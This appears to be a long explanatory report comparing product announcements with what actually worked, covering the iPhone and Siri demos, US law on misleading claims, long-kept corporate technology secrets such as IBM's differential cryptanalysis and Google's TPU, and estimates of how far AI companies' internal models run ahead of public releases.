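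Engineers found a sequence of tasks that the iPhone could usually complete, which they called the "golden path", and Jobs rehearsed it for days. He had several iPhones on stage so that he could switch when one ran short of memory. The team also set the phones to always show full signal strength. Only about a hundred iPhones existed, and some had visible assembly flaws.

Grignon was recalling events from nearly seven years before, and such stories tend to become exaggerated with retelling. The phone that the audience saw in January was much less reliable than it looked, but Apple released a working iPhone less than six months later, on 29 June, in the month that Jobs had promised.

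Apple overstated its progress on both the iPhone and Siri, with very different results. One likely reason is that the faults were of different kinds. Engineers can often find and remove the cause of a crash when a phone runs out of memory, but if a language model misinterprets a request, there may be no single faulty line of code to correct, and changes that fix one mistake can cause others.

### How much worked in each case

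The five cases fall into three groups: products that did not work at all, products that worked only on prepared examples, and products that worked unreliably. The table gives the most likely state of each product when the company first showed or announced it.

| Announcement | What existed inside | How much worked | When customers got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Model 91, 1964 | A design | Nothing | Late 1967 |
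| Tesla's self-driving film, October 2016 | A car that could complete a mapped route after failed attempts | Prepared examples only | Customers' cars still need supervision |
| Gemini film, December 2023 | A model that answered typed questions about still images | Prepared examples only; no evidence of live conversation | From spring 2025 |
| iPhone, January 2007 | About a hundred phones that often crashed | Most functions, unreliably | June 2007 |
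| New Siri, June 2024 | Disputed | Prepared examples, by Apple's account; nothing, by the former engineer's | September 2026, in beta |

The wait did not depend only on how much worked at the start. IBM had only a design but delivered in about three years, while Tesla had a car that could complete one route and ten years later has still not delivered what it showed. Building IBM's very fast calculator was demanding, but its engineers could define the task precisely, whereas Tesla's had to prepare for everything that might happen on a road.

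The audience at the iPhone's 2007 demonstration saw better evidence than people who watched Tesla's and Google's films. Jobs could hide the iPhone's crashes by choosing the order of tasks, but the phone still had to do each task in front of thousands of people, which Tesla's and Google's products did not have to do on film.

### What US law forbids

American law generally allows a company to announce something it has not built, as long as it does not mislead people about the facts. The rules differ for customers, shareholders and competitors.

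Customers can sue under state consumer-protection laws, as the iPhone buyers did. In California, courts usually ask whether an advertisement was likely to mislead a reasonable person. Several of these state laws do not require buyers to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Companies can still use *puffery*, vague praise that no sensible customer would treat as fact. "A new era for Siri" is probably puffery, but "Available now" is a factual claim because anyone can check it. An advertisement can also make a factual claim without words, for example by showing an actor ask a phone a question and get the right answer.

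Shareholders have a harder task. To win a fraud case under the Securities Exchange Act, they must prove that the company knowingly or with extreme recklessness made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors. They must also show that they relied on the statement when trading and that the falsehood caused their loss. A judge dismisses the case early unless the alleged facts make fraud at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. For Siri, the obvious innocent explanation is that Apple's managers were too optimistic.

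Since 1995 companies have also had a *safe harbour* for forward-looking statements, which include plans for their products. It protects a company that labels a statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without such warnings, shareholders lose unless they can prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Congress wanted companies to share their plans without facing a lawsuit whenever a plan failed.

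This protection is broad. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), shareholders sued over the company's goal of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, alleging that Musk knew it was impossible. The federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal. It ruled that the goal and Tesla's statement that it was "on track" were both forward-looking, and that Tesla had given adequate warnings. The same court would hear any appeal in the Siri case.

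The safe harbour does not cover false statements about the present. Apple's promise to release the Siri features over the following year was clearly about the future, but "Available now" was about the present. A film can be harder to classify, because viewers may take it as a plan for the product or as proof that the product already works. The classification may depend on the captions and on what the presenter says.

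A company also does not have to volunteer bad news. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone is not fraud under the main rule against misleading investors, though a half-truth can be. Apple could therefore say nothing about how often its prototype failed, unless its other statements gave investors the impression that it worked reliably.

Competitors can turn to antitrust law. When Judge Sporkin raised the issue of vaporware in the Microsoft case, the Justice Department argued that an early announcement breaks the law only if the company knows the announcement is false and it helps the company gain, keep or use market power. An honest mistake about a date does not meet that test, so it mattered a great deal what IBM's managers had believed about the Model 91.

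Prosecutors have brought criminal charges against a founder for false claims about what already worked. In 2016 Trevor Milton, founder of the truck maker Nikola, unveiled a prototype truck that could not drive under its own power and said that it "fully functions". Nikola later published a film of the truck travelling along a road, whose title described it as "in motion". The company had towed the truck to the top of a gentle slope and let it roll down. When this came out in 2020, Nikola replied that it had never said the truck in the film was driving under its own power. A jury convicted Milton of fraud in 2022 over his claims about Nikola's products and technology. He was appealing when President Trump pardoned him in March 2025.

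## How long have companies kept working technology out of sight?

Some companies have used working technology without telling the public. In the few cases with good dates, their lead over the public ranges from about a year to about two decades. IBM had the longest lead, having kept quiet about a way of breaking ciphers.

### IBM and differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's team designed a cipher that became a US national standard in 1977, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole algorithm, but neither the government nor IBM explained why the team had designed it that way.

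Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (May 1994) that the team had known about a powerful attack called *differential cryptanalysis* "as early as 1974" and had built DES to resist it.

The attack compares pairs of messages. Suppose that part of one message is 1010 and the same part of another is 0110. They differ in their first two digits, which is written as 1100. The cipher mixes each with a secret key, say 0011, by flipping every digit where the key has a 1. The results, 1001 and 0101, still differ by 1100. An attacker who chose both messages therefore knows the difference after this step without knowing the key.

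DES then passes the digits through lookup tables that turn six digits into four. Some output differences are more common than others. In one table, a certain input difference leads to one particular output difference a quarter of the time, whereas each of the 16 possible output differences would be equally likely if the table hid differences perfectly. The attacker predicts a chain of likely differences through the cipher's 16 rounds of scrambling, then has many pairs of messages encrypted until one pair comes out with the predicted final difference. That pair probably followed the predicted chain, so the attacker can use it to work out part of the key.

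IBM's team made every such chain improbable. Their rules allowed no output difference to occur more than a quarter of the time, and forced any chain to pass through many tables. At that rate, a chain through ten tables works at most about once in a million attempts. Breaking the full cipher this way takes about 160 trillion messages, which the attacker must choose and get the target's machine to encrypt.

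Outsiders worked out the method between 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against another cipher, and 1990, when Sean Murphy published it. Soon afterwards, Biham and Shamir showed in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that the method could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC.

IBM's private lead therefore lasted about 16 years if it ended when outsiders published the method, or 20 years if it ended with IBM's own account. The first figure is the better measure, because by 1990 anyone could learn the attack without IBM's help.

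The lookup tables in DES support Coppersmith's claim that IBM knew about the attack before others published it. They resist it much better than random tables would, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, and they had been public since the 1970s, so nobody could have improved them later. This evidence matters because Coppersmith had helped to design DES and wanted to defend it, and it is easy to claim an old discovery after others have published it. The tables were in print for well over a decade before then, but only someone who already knew the attack could have recognised what they showed.

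The reason for the secrecy was national security. IBM had discussed DES with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency. Publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and so reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. Coppersmith does not say who made the decision, but according to the encyclopedia article's summary of Steven Levy's history of the subject, the NSA asked IBM to keep the technique secret.

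The silence also harmed IBM's reputation. Many people suspected that the unexplained tables hid a "trap door", a deliberate weakness that would let someone read the messages, and IBM couldn't rebut this without revealing the attack.

### Google's chips

Google kept a much more ordinary commercial secret, a chip called the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) that runs neural networks, the software behind most modern AI. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google had considered special chips since 2006 but had enough spare computers to manage without them. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres. They designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months.

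Google announced the chip on 18 May 2016 in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, where Jouppi (2016) called it a "stealthy project" and said it had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year. The 2017 paper dates its first use there to 2015, so Google must have installed it between January and mid-May of that year. That gives a private lead of 12 to 17 months.

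The choice of standard hardly matters here, unlike with the new Siri, because the first chips were running real applications in the data centres within 22 days of their first test. They later helped with search results and Street View. They also ran AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Google revealed the chips two months after those matches, which millions of people had watched.

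A technology kept secret only briefly can also give a company a large advantage. Google hid the TPU for little more than a year, but said its efficiency gain was equal to about seven years of normal progress in chips. A rival that learned of it in May 2016 still had to spend years designing its own chip.

Google kept one part of the next version, the TPU v2, secret for far longer. It revealed the chip in May 2017, the same month it put it into service, and soon offered outside customers the use of its TPUs. But the v2 contained SparseCore, a unit for the calculations behind recommendations, such as those in advertising and on YouTube. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, note that Google did not disclose SparseCore until its 2023 paper on the TPU v4. That was a private lead of about six years for this part of the chip.

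### AlphaEvolve

On 14 May 2025, Google announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, automatic tests score them, and the models then try to improve the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported at the time that one of the system's results, a rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, had been in use "for over a year". The rule recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, or about one machine in 140.

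The private lead was therefore more than 12 months, but how much more is unknown. That lead applies only to the ability to find that rule. The announcement described many other results, including a faster way to multiply certain matrices, and the early 2024 version of AlphaEvolve may not have been able to produce them. Google had published an earlier system of the same general kind in 2023, so specialists knew about the approach but not how well it now worked.

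Customers waited longer. Google first offered AlphaEvolve to a limited group, then released it to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). By then Google had been using the scheduling rule for at least 25 months.

### Apple's car

Apple worked on a car for about ten years and never announced it. Gurman (2024) reported in *Apple pulls the plug on trying to create its own electric car* that the project began around 2014, cost billions of dollars and ended on 27 February 2024, when executives told the nearly 2,000 people working on it. Apple declined to comment.

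Apple's secret car project struggled almost from the start, and ten years of work did not produce a car far beyond what other companies were selling. Apple first wanted a fully autonomous car with an interior like a limousine's. Shortly before the project ended, the company was considering a delay until 2028 and a much less ambitious car, which would assist a driver instead of replacing one. Executives still doubted that this car, at around $100,000, would be profitable enough.

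The public knew about Apple's car project despite the company's silence. The press had been reporting on it since early 2015, and in 2021 Hyundai revealed that it was in talks with Apple, according to Readly's *End of the road for Apple Car development* (2024). But outsiders could not tell how well the car worked. Nothing public shows that Apple ever had a car that did what the company wanted, so there is no private lead to calculate.

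| Technology | In use inside | When outsiders learned of it | Private lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM) | By 1974 | 1990 from other researchers, 1994 from IBM | About 16 or 20 years |
| First TPU (Google) | January to May 2015 | May 2016 | 12 to 17 months |
| SparseCore (Google) | By May 2017 | 2023 | About 6 years |
| AlphaEvolve (Google) | Before mid-May 2024 | May 2025 | More than 12 months |
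| Apple's car | No evidence that it met Apple's aims | Press reports from 2015, never announced | Cannot be calculated |

### What lets a secret last

Companies can most easily hide technology that they use but do not sell. Nobody outside Google could buy a TPU and take it apart, and AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule changed nothing that a customer would notice. Google also had little reason to advertise either. Once it had computing time to sell with the TPU v2, the private lead shrank to almost nothing. A company can also hide something inside a product it sells, as with SparseCore and DES, if customers can use the product without understanding that part.

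Secrets last longer when few people know them. Coppersmith names ten members of the DES team, whereas Apple's car project had nearly 2,000 staff. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any year. Ten people then have an 85 per cent chance of keeping it for 16 years, while 2,000 people have a 14 per cent chance of keeping it for one.

A company can also keep a discovery secret for longer if nobody else is close to making it. In 1974 few people outside governments studied ciphers seriously. No outsider published anything like IBM's attack for 14 years, and then several researchers came upon its main ideas within about two years. This suggests that IBM's lead lasted because the field was small, and that it would have been much shorter if IBM had made the discovery in 1985.

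IBM also had a government asking it to stay silent, which can keep a company quiet even when it would gain commercially from speaking. Google had only commercial reasons for secrecy. Jouppi and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that within four months of the TPU announcement Intel had spent billions of dollars on two makers of AI chips, and that investors put $1.5 billion into 45 chip start-ups over 18 months. They work for Google and credit the TPU with inspiring this spending, but AI was booming anyway and some of the money would probably have come without it. Still, a company would fear this reaction if it expected an announcement to confirm that a market was worth entering.

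### How secrets get out

Independent discovery ended IBM's lead, and Google ended its own by announcing the TPU and AlphaEvolve. Partners can also reveal a project, as Hyundai did, and so can recruitment. Electronic Design's TPU report, *Google Builds Custom Processors for Machine Learning*, observed that Google had been quietly hiring chip designers for years. The hiring was a good clue that Google was working on a chip, but it didn't show that the chip was finished.

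A company must choose between keeping an invention secret and patenting it. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, although a US applicant who doesn't file abroad can ask to keep it private until the patent is granted. Google applied for patents on the TPU in 2015, so parts of the design were due to become public by mid-2017 at the latest, even if the company announced nothing.

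Employees who leave take what they know with them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that competitors were luring staff away from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, with large cash offers and shares. People at leading AI laboratories told Albergotti (2026) that researchers change employers so quickly that their work might as well be published. But researchers who move tell their new colleagues, not the public, so a method can become known within the industry long before anyone else hears of it.

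Contracts can slow disclosure. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff in London objected in November 2026 to contract terms that restrict criticism of the company for life. Google says it does not apply these terms to former employees and has already changed the contracts of new ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

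### DeepMind's rules on publishing research

For years Google gave up many of its private leads by publishing its research. Its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave competitors the basis for products such as ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become much more reluctant to publish, based on interviews with seven of its current and former scientists. One of them could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer work today.

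DeepMind now holds generative AI papers it considers "strategic" for six months before publishing them, according to a story excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former staff said DeepMind was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

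The scientists were anonymous, but in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then led DeepMind, confirmed the general trend they described. He told Albergotti that commercial pressure meant some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. He also thought the loss of openness was slowing AI progress, unlike the laboratory staff who said secrecy made little difference.

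A six-month embargo is short compared with IBM's 16 years, but AI methods can spread quickly. Transformers made up 21 per cent of the AI work on Google's own systems only 15 months after the paper introducing them appeared, according to the company's 2026 history of its chips. The embargo is also only the minimum delay. If DeepMind never approves a paper, outsiders will learn of its contents only if someone else makes the same discovery or a member of staff talks.

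These rules cover research papers, not products. Google can sell a model while keeping the method behind it secret, as IBM sold DES equipment without explaining the cipher's tables. A company may also keep an entire general-purpose model to itself for a time, but that lead has to be measured separately.

### The failures nobody records

Any list of secret projects probably contains too many successes. A company that has secretly built something impressive will usually want credit for it eventually, as Google did with the TPU, but it can close a failed project without ever announcing it. Apple's failure is well known partly because the project was so large that the news reached Bloomberg on the day staff were told.

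Suppose a company runs 20 secret projects, of which 4 succeed and 16 fail. It announces the 4 successes, and one failure leaks. Outsiders then see that 4 of the 5 projects they know about worked, a success rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. They would be wrong to assume that the company's next secret project is likely to be a breakthrough.

The lengths of the known leads may be misleading in the other direction, because no list can include the secrets companies still keep. Coppersmith published IBM's account only after outsiders had found the attack. If they hadn't found it, IBM might have stayed silent for much longer, and its lead would be missing from the table.

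## How far ahead of public releases are AI companies' internal models?

AI companies use their newest models before anyone else can. In the few cases with public dates, a company had the model, or the research behind it, one to ten months before outsiders could use it or read about what it could do. The longest delays date from 2022 to 2024 and the shortest from 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap has shrunk, because the delays are measured from different events.

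A large language model has no single completion date. In its initial training, or *pretraining*, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems. Staff then use early versions, safety teams and outside specialists look for dangerous abilities, and customers get the model last. One could reasonably measure the delay before public release from any of the earlier stages.

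### Four models with known dates

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of initial training, about August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | First press reports of the research, November 2023 | Release of preview versions, 12 September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Publication of test results, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
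| Model 2 (Anthropic) | In existence by 15 July 2026 | Disclosure, 14 August 2026 | At least 30 days; no plan for release |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders that Buck Shlegeris drafted for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training about seven months before the release, but did not yet have a finished product. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development. The delay would be much shorter if measured from the day GPT-4 was ready for customers.

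o1 was the first of OpenAI's *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2023 the press reported on a project at OpenAI called Q*, which Buck and Anders treat as the beginning of o1. Ten months could be too short, because the research began before journalists heard of it. It could also be too long, because an early research result is not a finished model. And this clock starts with a leak, so outsiders had a hint of the work throughout the ten months, though they didn't know how well it would turn out.

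Mythos Preview has the most precise starting date. Early signs in training suggested such strong abilities that Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff received an early version on 24 February, but most of the published results describe the final version, so the model may have improved during the 42 days.

The 42 days measure a private lead, since outsiders learned from the test results what the model could do. But hardly any outsiders could use it. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, including organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix such flaws before attackers found them.

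Ordinary customers first got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes this newer model as a restricted version of Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners received. When a customer asks Fable 5 for help with a risky cybersecurity task, an older model answers instead. By June, the public could therefore use most of the new abilities, but not the cybersecurity ability that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

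### What Anthropic disclosed about Model 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revealed on 14 August that the company had a model stronger than Mythos 5, which it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and longer tasks it could do by itself. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

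The document covers the period up to 15 July, so Model 2 existed at least 30 days before outsiders heard of it. The private lead could be much longer, because Anthropic has not said when the model first worked. Model 2 may never be released. Anthropic has since released newer models, and customers may already have one as good as Model 2 under a different name.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic describing Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered it a smaller advance than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's two main measurements suggest different sizes for the advance.

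One test uses 449 real problems from Anthropic's own research. In *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reports that Model 2 solved 62.8 per cent of them, Mythos 5 solved 50.3 per cent, and the older Mythos Preview solved 54.8 per cent. With 449 problems, chance could easily explain Mythos Preview's lead over Mythos 5, but probably not Model 2's 12.5-point lead. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would need to score at least 85 per cent.

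The other is an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on it, with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz equates that with about a month of progress, but suspects the index understates the lead because Anthropic may have built Model 2 for internal work rather than general skill. If so, Model 2 could be far ahead as a research assistant but offer most customers little new.

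### When outside testers got the models

Comparisons would be fairer if they counted from the same event for every model. One option is the day a company first gave the model to outside testers, since the model must have existed by then. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists many of these dates. An AI model compiled the list from public documents, and miclchen checked only some of the entries, so individual dates could be wrong.

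Outside testers had versions of GPT-4o about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. The evaluation organisation METR received o1-mini 15 days before release and GPT-5 four weeks before. Testers received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 three weeks before its release that April.

These intervals are much shorter than GPT-4's seven months, but they are only minimum ages for the models at release, because a company can use a model for months before showing it to a tester. For o1, the delay is about two weeks if counted from METR's access to o1-mini, and ten months if counted from the first reports of Q*. Shorter testing periods could mean that companies now release models sooner, or only that they give testers less time.

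### An insider's 2.5-month advantage

Dates of training and release don't show how much better informed an employee is than an outsider. To estimate this, Buck Shlegeris and Anders compare an imaginary crystal ball, which reveals everything Shlegeris would otherwise learn over the next *n* months, with the private information that comes with a job at a leading AI company. Shlegeris's median guess is that the two would be equally useful for helping AI go well if *n* were 2.5.

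Shlegeris reached this figure by judgement after considering three kinds of private information:

- **Safety work.** Employees know much more about how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how seriously colleagues take the problems. Shlegeris considers this the most important kind.
- **Capabilities.** They see new models early, but in 2026 usually not by much, because companies tend to release models soon after training and testing them.
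- **Methods.** They know about technical advances before publication. OpenAI and Anthropic staff, for example, knew how to balance a model's size against its training data before DeepMind published the rule. Shlegeris thinks few such secrets matter for safety.

Shlegeris informally asked company staff, whose median answer was similar. People who work at these companies may also disagree about which information is useful. The estimate is for a researcher who hears industry rumours and often talks to staff. Someone who relies on the news would gain more from a job at one of these companies.

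An insider also sees only part of the industry. Employees know their own company's secrets, except for some projects restricted to small groups, but have to wait for news of its competitors. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee's knowledge is closer to the chief executive's than to a well-informed outsider's. Even people with full access can misjudge what they have, as when ChatGPT's success surprised the people who had built it.

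So the 2.5 months are not an average delay between internal use and release. A company could hold back a model for six months without outsiders missing much if it were only slightly better than those on sale. A company could also release every model immediately and still keep valuable secrets about how it trained them.

Buck and Anders expect the advantage to shrink at first. When several companies have models of similar quality, each loses customers by waiting, and they doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. Mythos Preview is a partial exception. Despite strong competitors, Anthropic kept it from ordinary customers because of what it could do. According to Axios, OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cybersecurity abilities. As models improve, dangerous abilities give companies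 a stronger reason to delay releases despite competition.

Buck and Anders think the advantage could become much larger later. A company whose models speed up its own research might get so far ahead that it no longer needed to release them to compete. It could sell finished applications that reveal little about the underlying model, and its staff might gossip less. Laws that require companies to report on their internal models could offset some of this.

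### Will companies keep research models to themselves?

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI that can do AI research. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend, for instance on the company or on governments.

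The figure in the paper's abstract is higher: 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. This statement is looser than the one behind the count of ten, and some people who said "it depends" may have agreed with it. Neither figure represents AI researchers in general, because most of the 182 people the team invited did not take part, and the team recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations.

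The reasons they gave are more useful than the totals. Twelve mentioned competitive advantage, because a company that sells an excellent research assistant also helps its rivals. Ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to run its own research. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. At that ratio, serving customers would be worth as much to the company as research only if they paid ten times what the computing cost.

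On the other side, ten people thought companies had a financial reason to release their models. AI companies have to raise billions of dollars from investors who want to see revenue, and a model that nobody can buy earns none directly. One start-up founder thought researchers worried so much about superintelligence that they forgot about the need for revenue. Seven people thought a government might step in to stop a company from keeping such a model to itself.

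By late 2026 both groups were partly right. The interviewers had defined a research-capable system as one that could meaningfully contribute to developing leading AI models. Companies were selling models that met this broad definition, but Anthropic kept Model 2 for its own staff, and OpenAI had built its automated research intern for its own researchers.

Few of the interviewees seem to have foreseen a compromise like Fable 5. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic added filters that detect requests for help with developing leading language models, such as designing the initial training process or specialised chips. An older model answers those requests instead. Most AI research is unaffected, but a customer can have the company's latest model and still be unable to use it for the work the interviews covered. Release dates alone can therefore make the gap look smaller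 than it is.

### Converting months into capability

How much a three-month delay matters depends on how quickly models improve. The research group Epoch AI measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch fitted a straight line through the scores of models that were the best available when they came out. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model.

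The conversion is a multiplication:

hidden capability = points gained per year × delay in years

At 14 points a year, Shlegeris's 2.5 months equal about 3 points, and seven months equal about 8. Three points is roughly the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart in spring 2026. Eight is close to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. The last column below is calculated as if progress had become twice as fast.

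| Delay | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 months | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 7 months | 3.5 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| 10 months | 5.0 | 11.7 | 23.3 |

The column for 6 points a year applies to GPT-4, since OpenAI developed it before reasoning models. At that rate, its seven-month delay amounted to a gap of about 3.5 points, less than half of what the same delay would produce at the newer rate. A company could have halved its delays since 2023 and still have a slightly larger gap between its internal and public models.

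The conversion assumes that progress is smooth, which it isn't when a company makes a breakthrough. o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the best model Epoch had listed before it, a gain that would have taken more than a year at the old rate. Anyone who had known about o1's ten-month delay and used the trend would have expected a gain of only 5 points.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for a recent leading model is typically about 3 points either way, which is at least as large as the gain from a 2.5-month lead. An outsider therefore can't detect a hidden lead of that size just by checking whether released models have fallen below the trend.

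In mid-July 2026 the best released model, Fable 5, scored 162.5, slightly below Epoch's trend line of 163.4. Anthropic's internal Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Fable 5 on Anthropic's own index. If a point on that index is worth the same as one on Epoch's, Model 2 would score 164, close to the trend, and the missing progress may have been inside Anthropic. But each score has an error of several points, so this could easily be a coincidence.

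### How fast Anthropic was improving

The best evidence about the speed of progress inside an AI company comes from METR, an outside organization that Anthropic let in. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

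METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation, which used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

If AI progress doubles in speed, a model that staff have had for six weeks is as far ahead of public releases as one they had for three months at the old pace. The company would have to halve its delays to keep the capability gap the same. If it kept the same delay while progress continued to accelerate, the gap would grow every month, even though nobody had become more secretive.

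The estimate of two is far from certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers. Progress on open-ended work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, may be slower.

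Epoch's scores for released models allow a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI. Over the same two periods, the best score from any company rose by 15 and then 18 points a year, an increase of only a fifth. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore a poor guide to how much progress the whole industry is keeping private.

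Outsiders can't examine most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. This is better than relying on the company's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence, much of which METR warns could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

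The assessment also showed that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the warning threshold it had chosen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

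The public statement made the result seem much further from the threshold than it was, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders learned this on 5 November, 12 weeks after the public version appeared. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

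METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the following year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats that finding as a sign that AI could be largely improving itself within a year, but he is extrapolating from a short and noisy record. The conclusion about secrecy does not depend on further acceleration. Even if progress stays at double its earlier rate, a delay that seemed harmless in 2024 hides twice as much progress.

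### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Since October 2026, outsiders have had more direct evidence, because AI companies have published their internal models' answers to famous open problems. Anyone with the right training can check a proof without access to the model, which isn't true of a benchmark score or a statement that staff find a model useful.

In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which overturned two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. One concerns how quickly a computer can tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The improvement in speed is tiny, but many researchers had believed any such improvement was impossible.

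On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, describe their methods or say when they had found the weaknesses. They had told the US government before making the announcement. Outsiders can't check the result as they can a published proof, but Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that it was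 valid. IBM, by contrast, kept its knowledge of a cipher-breaking method secret for about 16 years.

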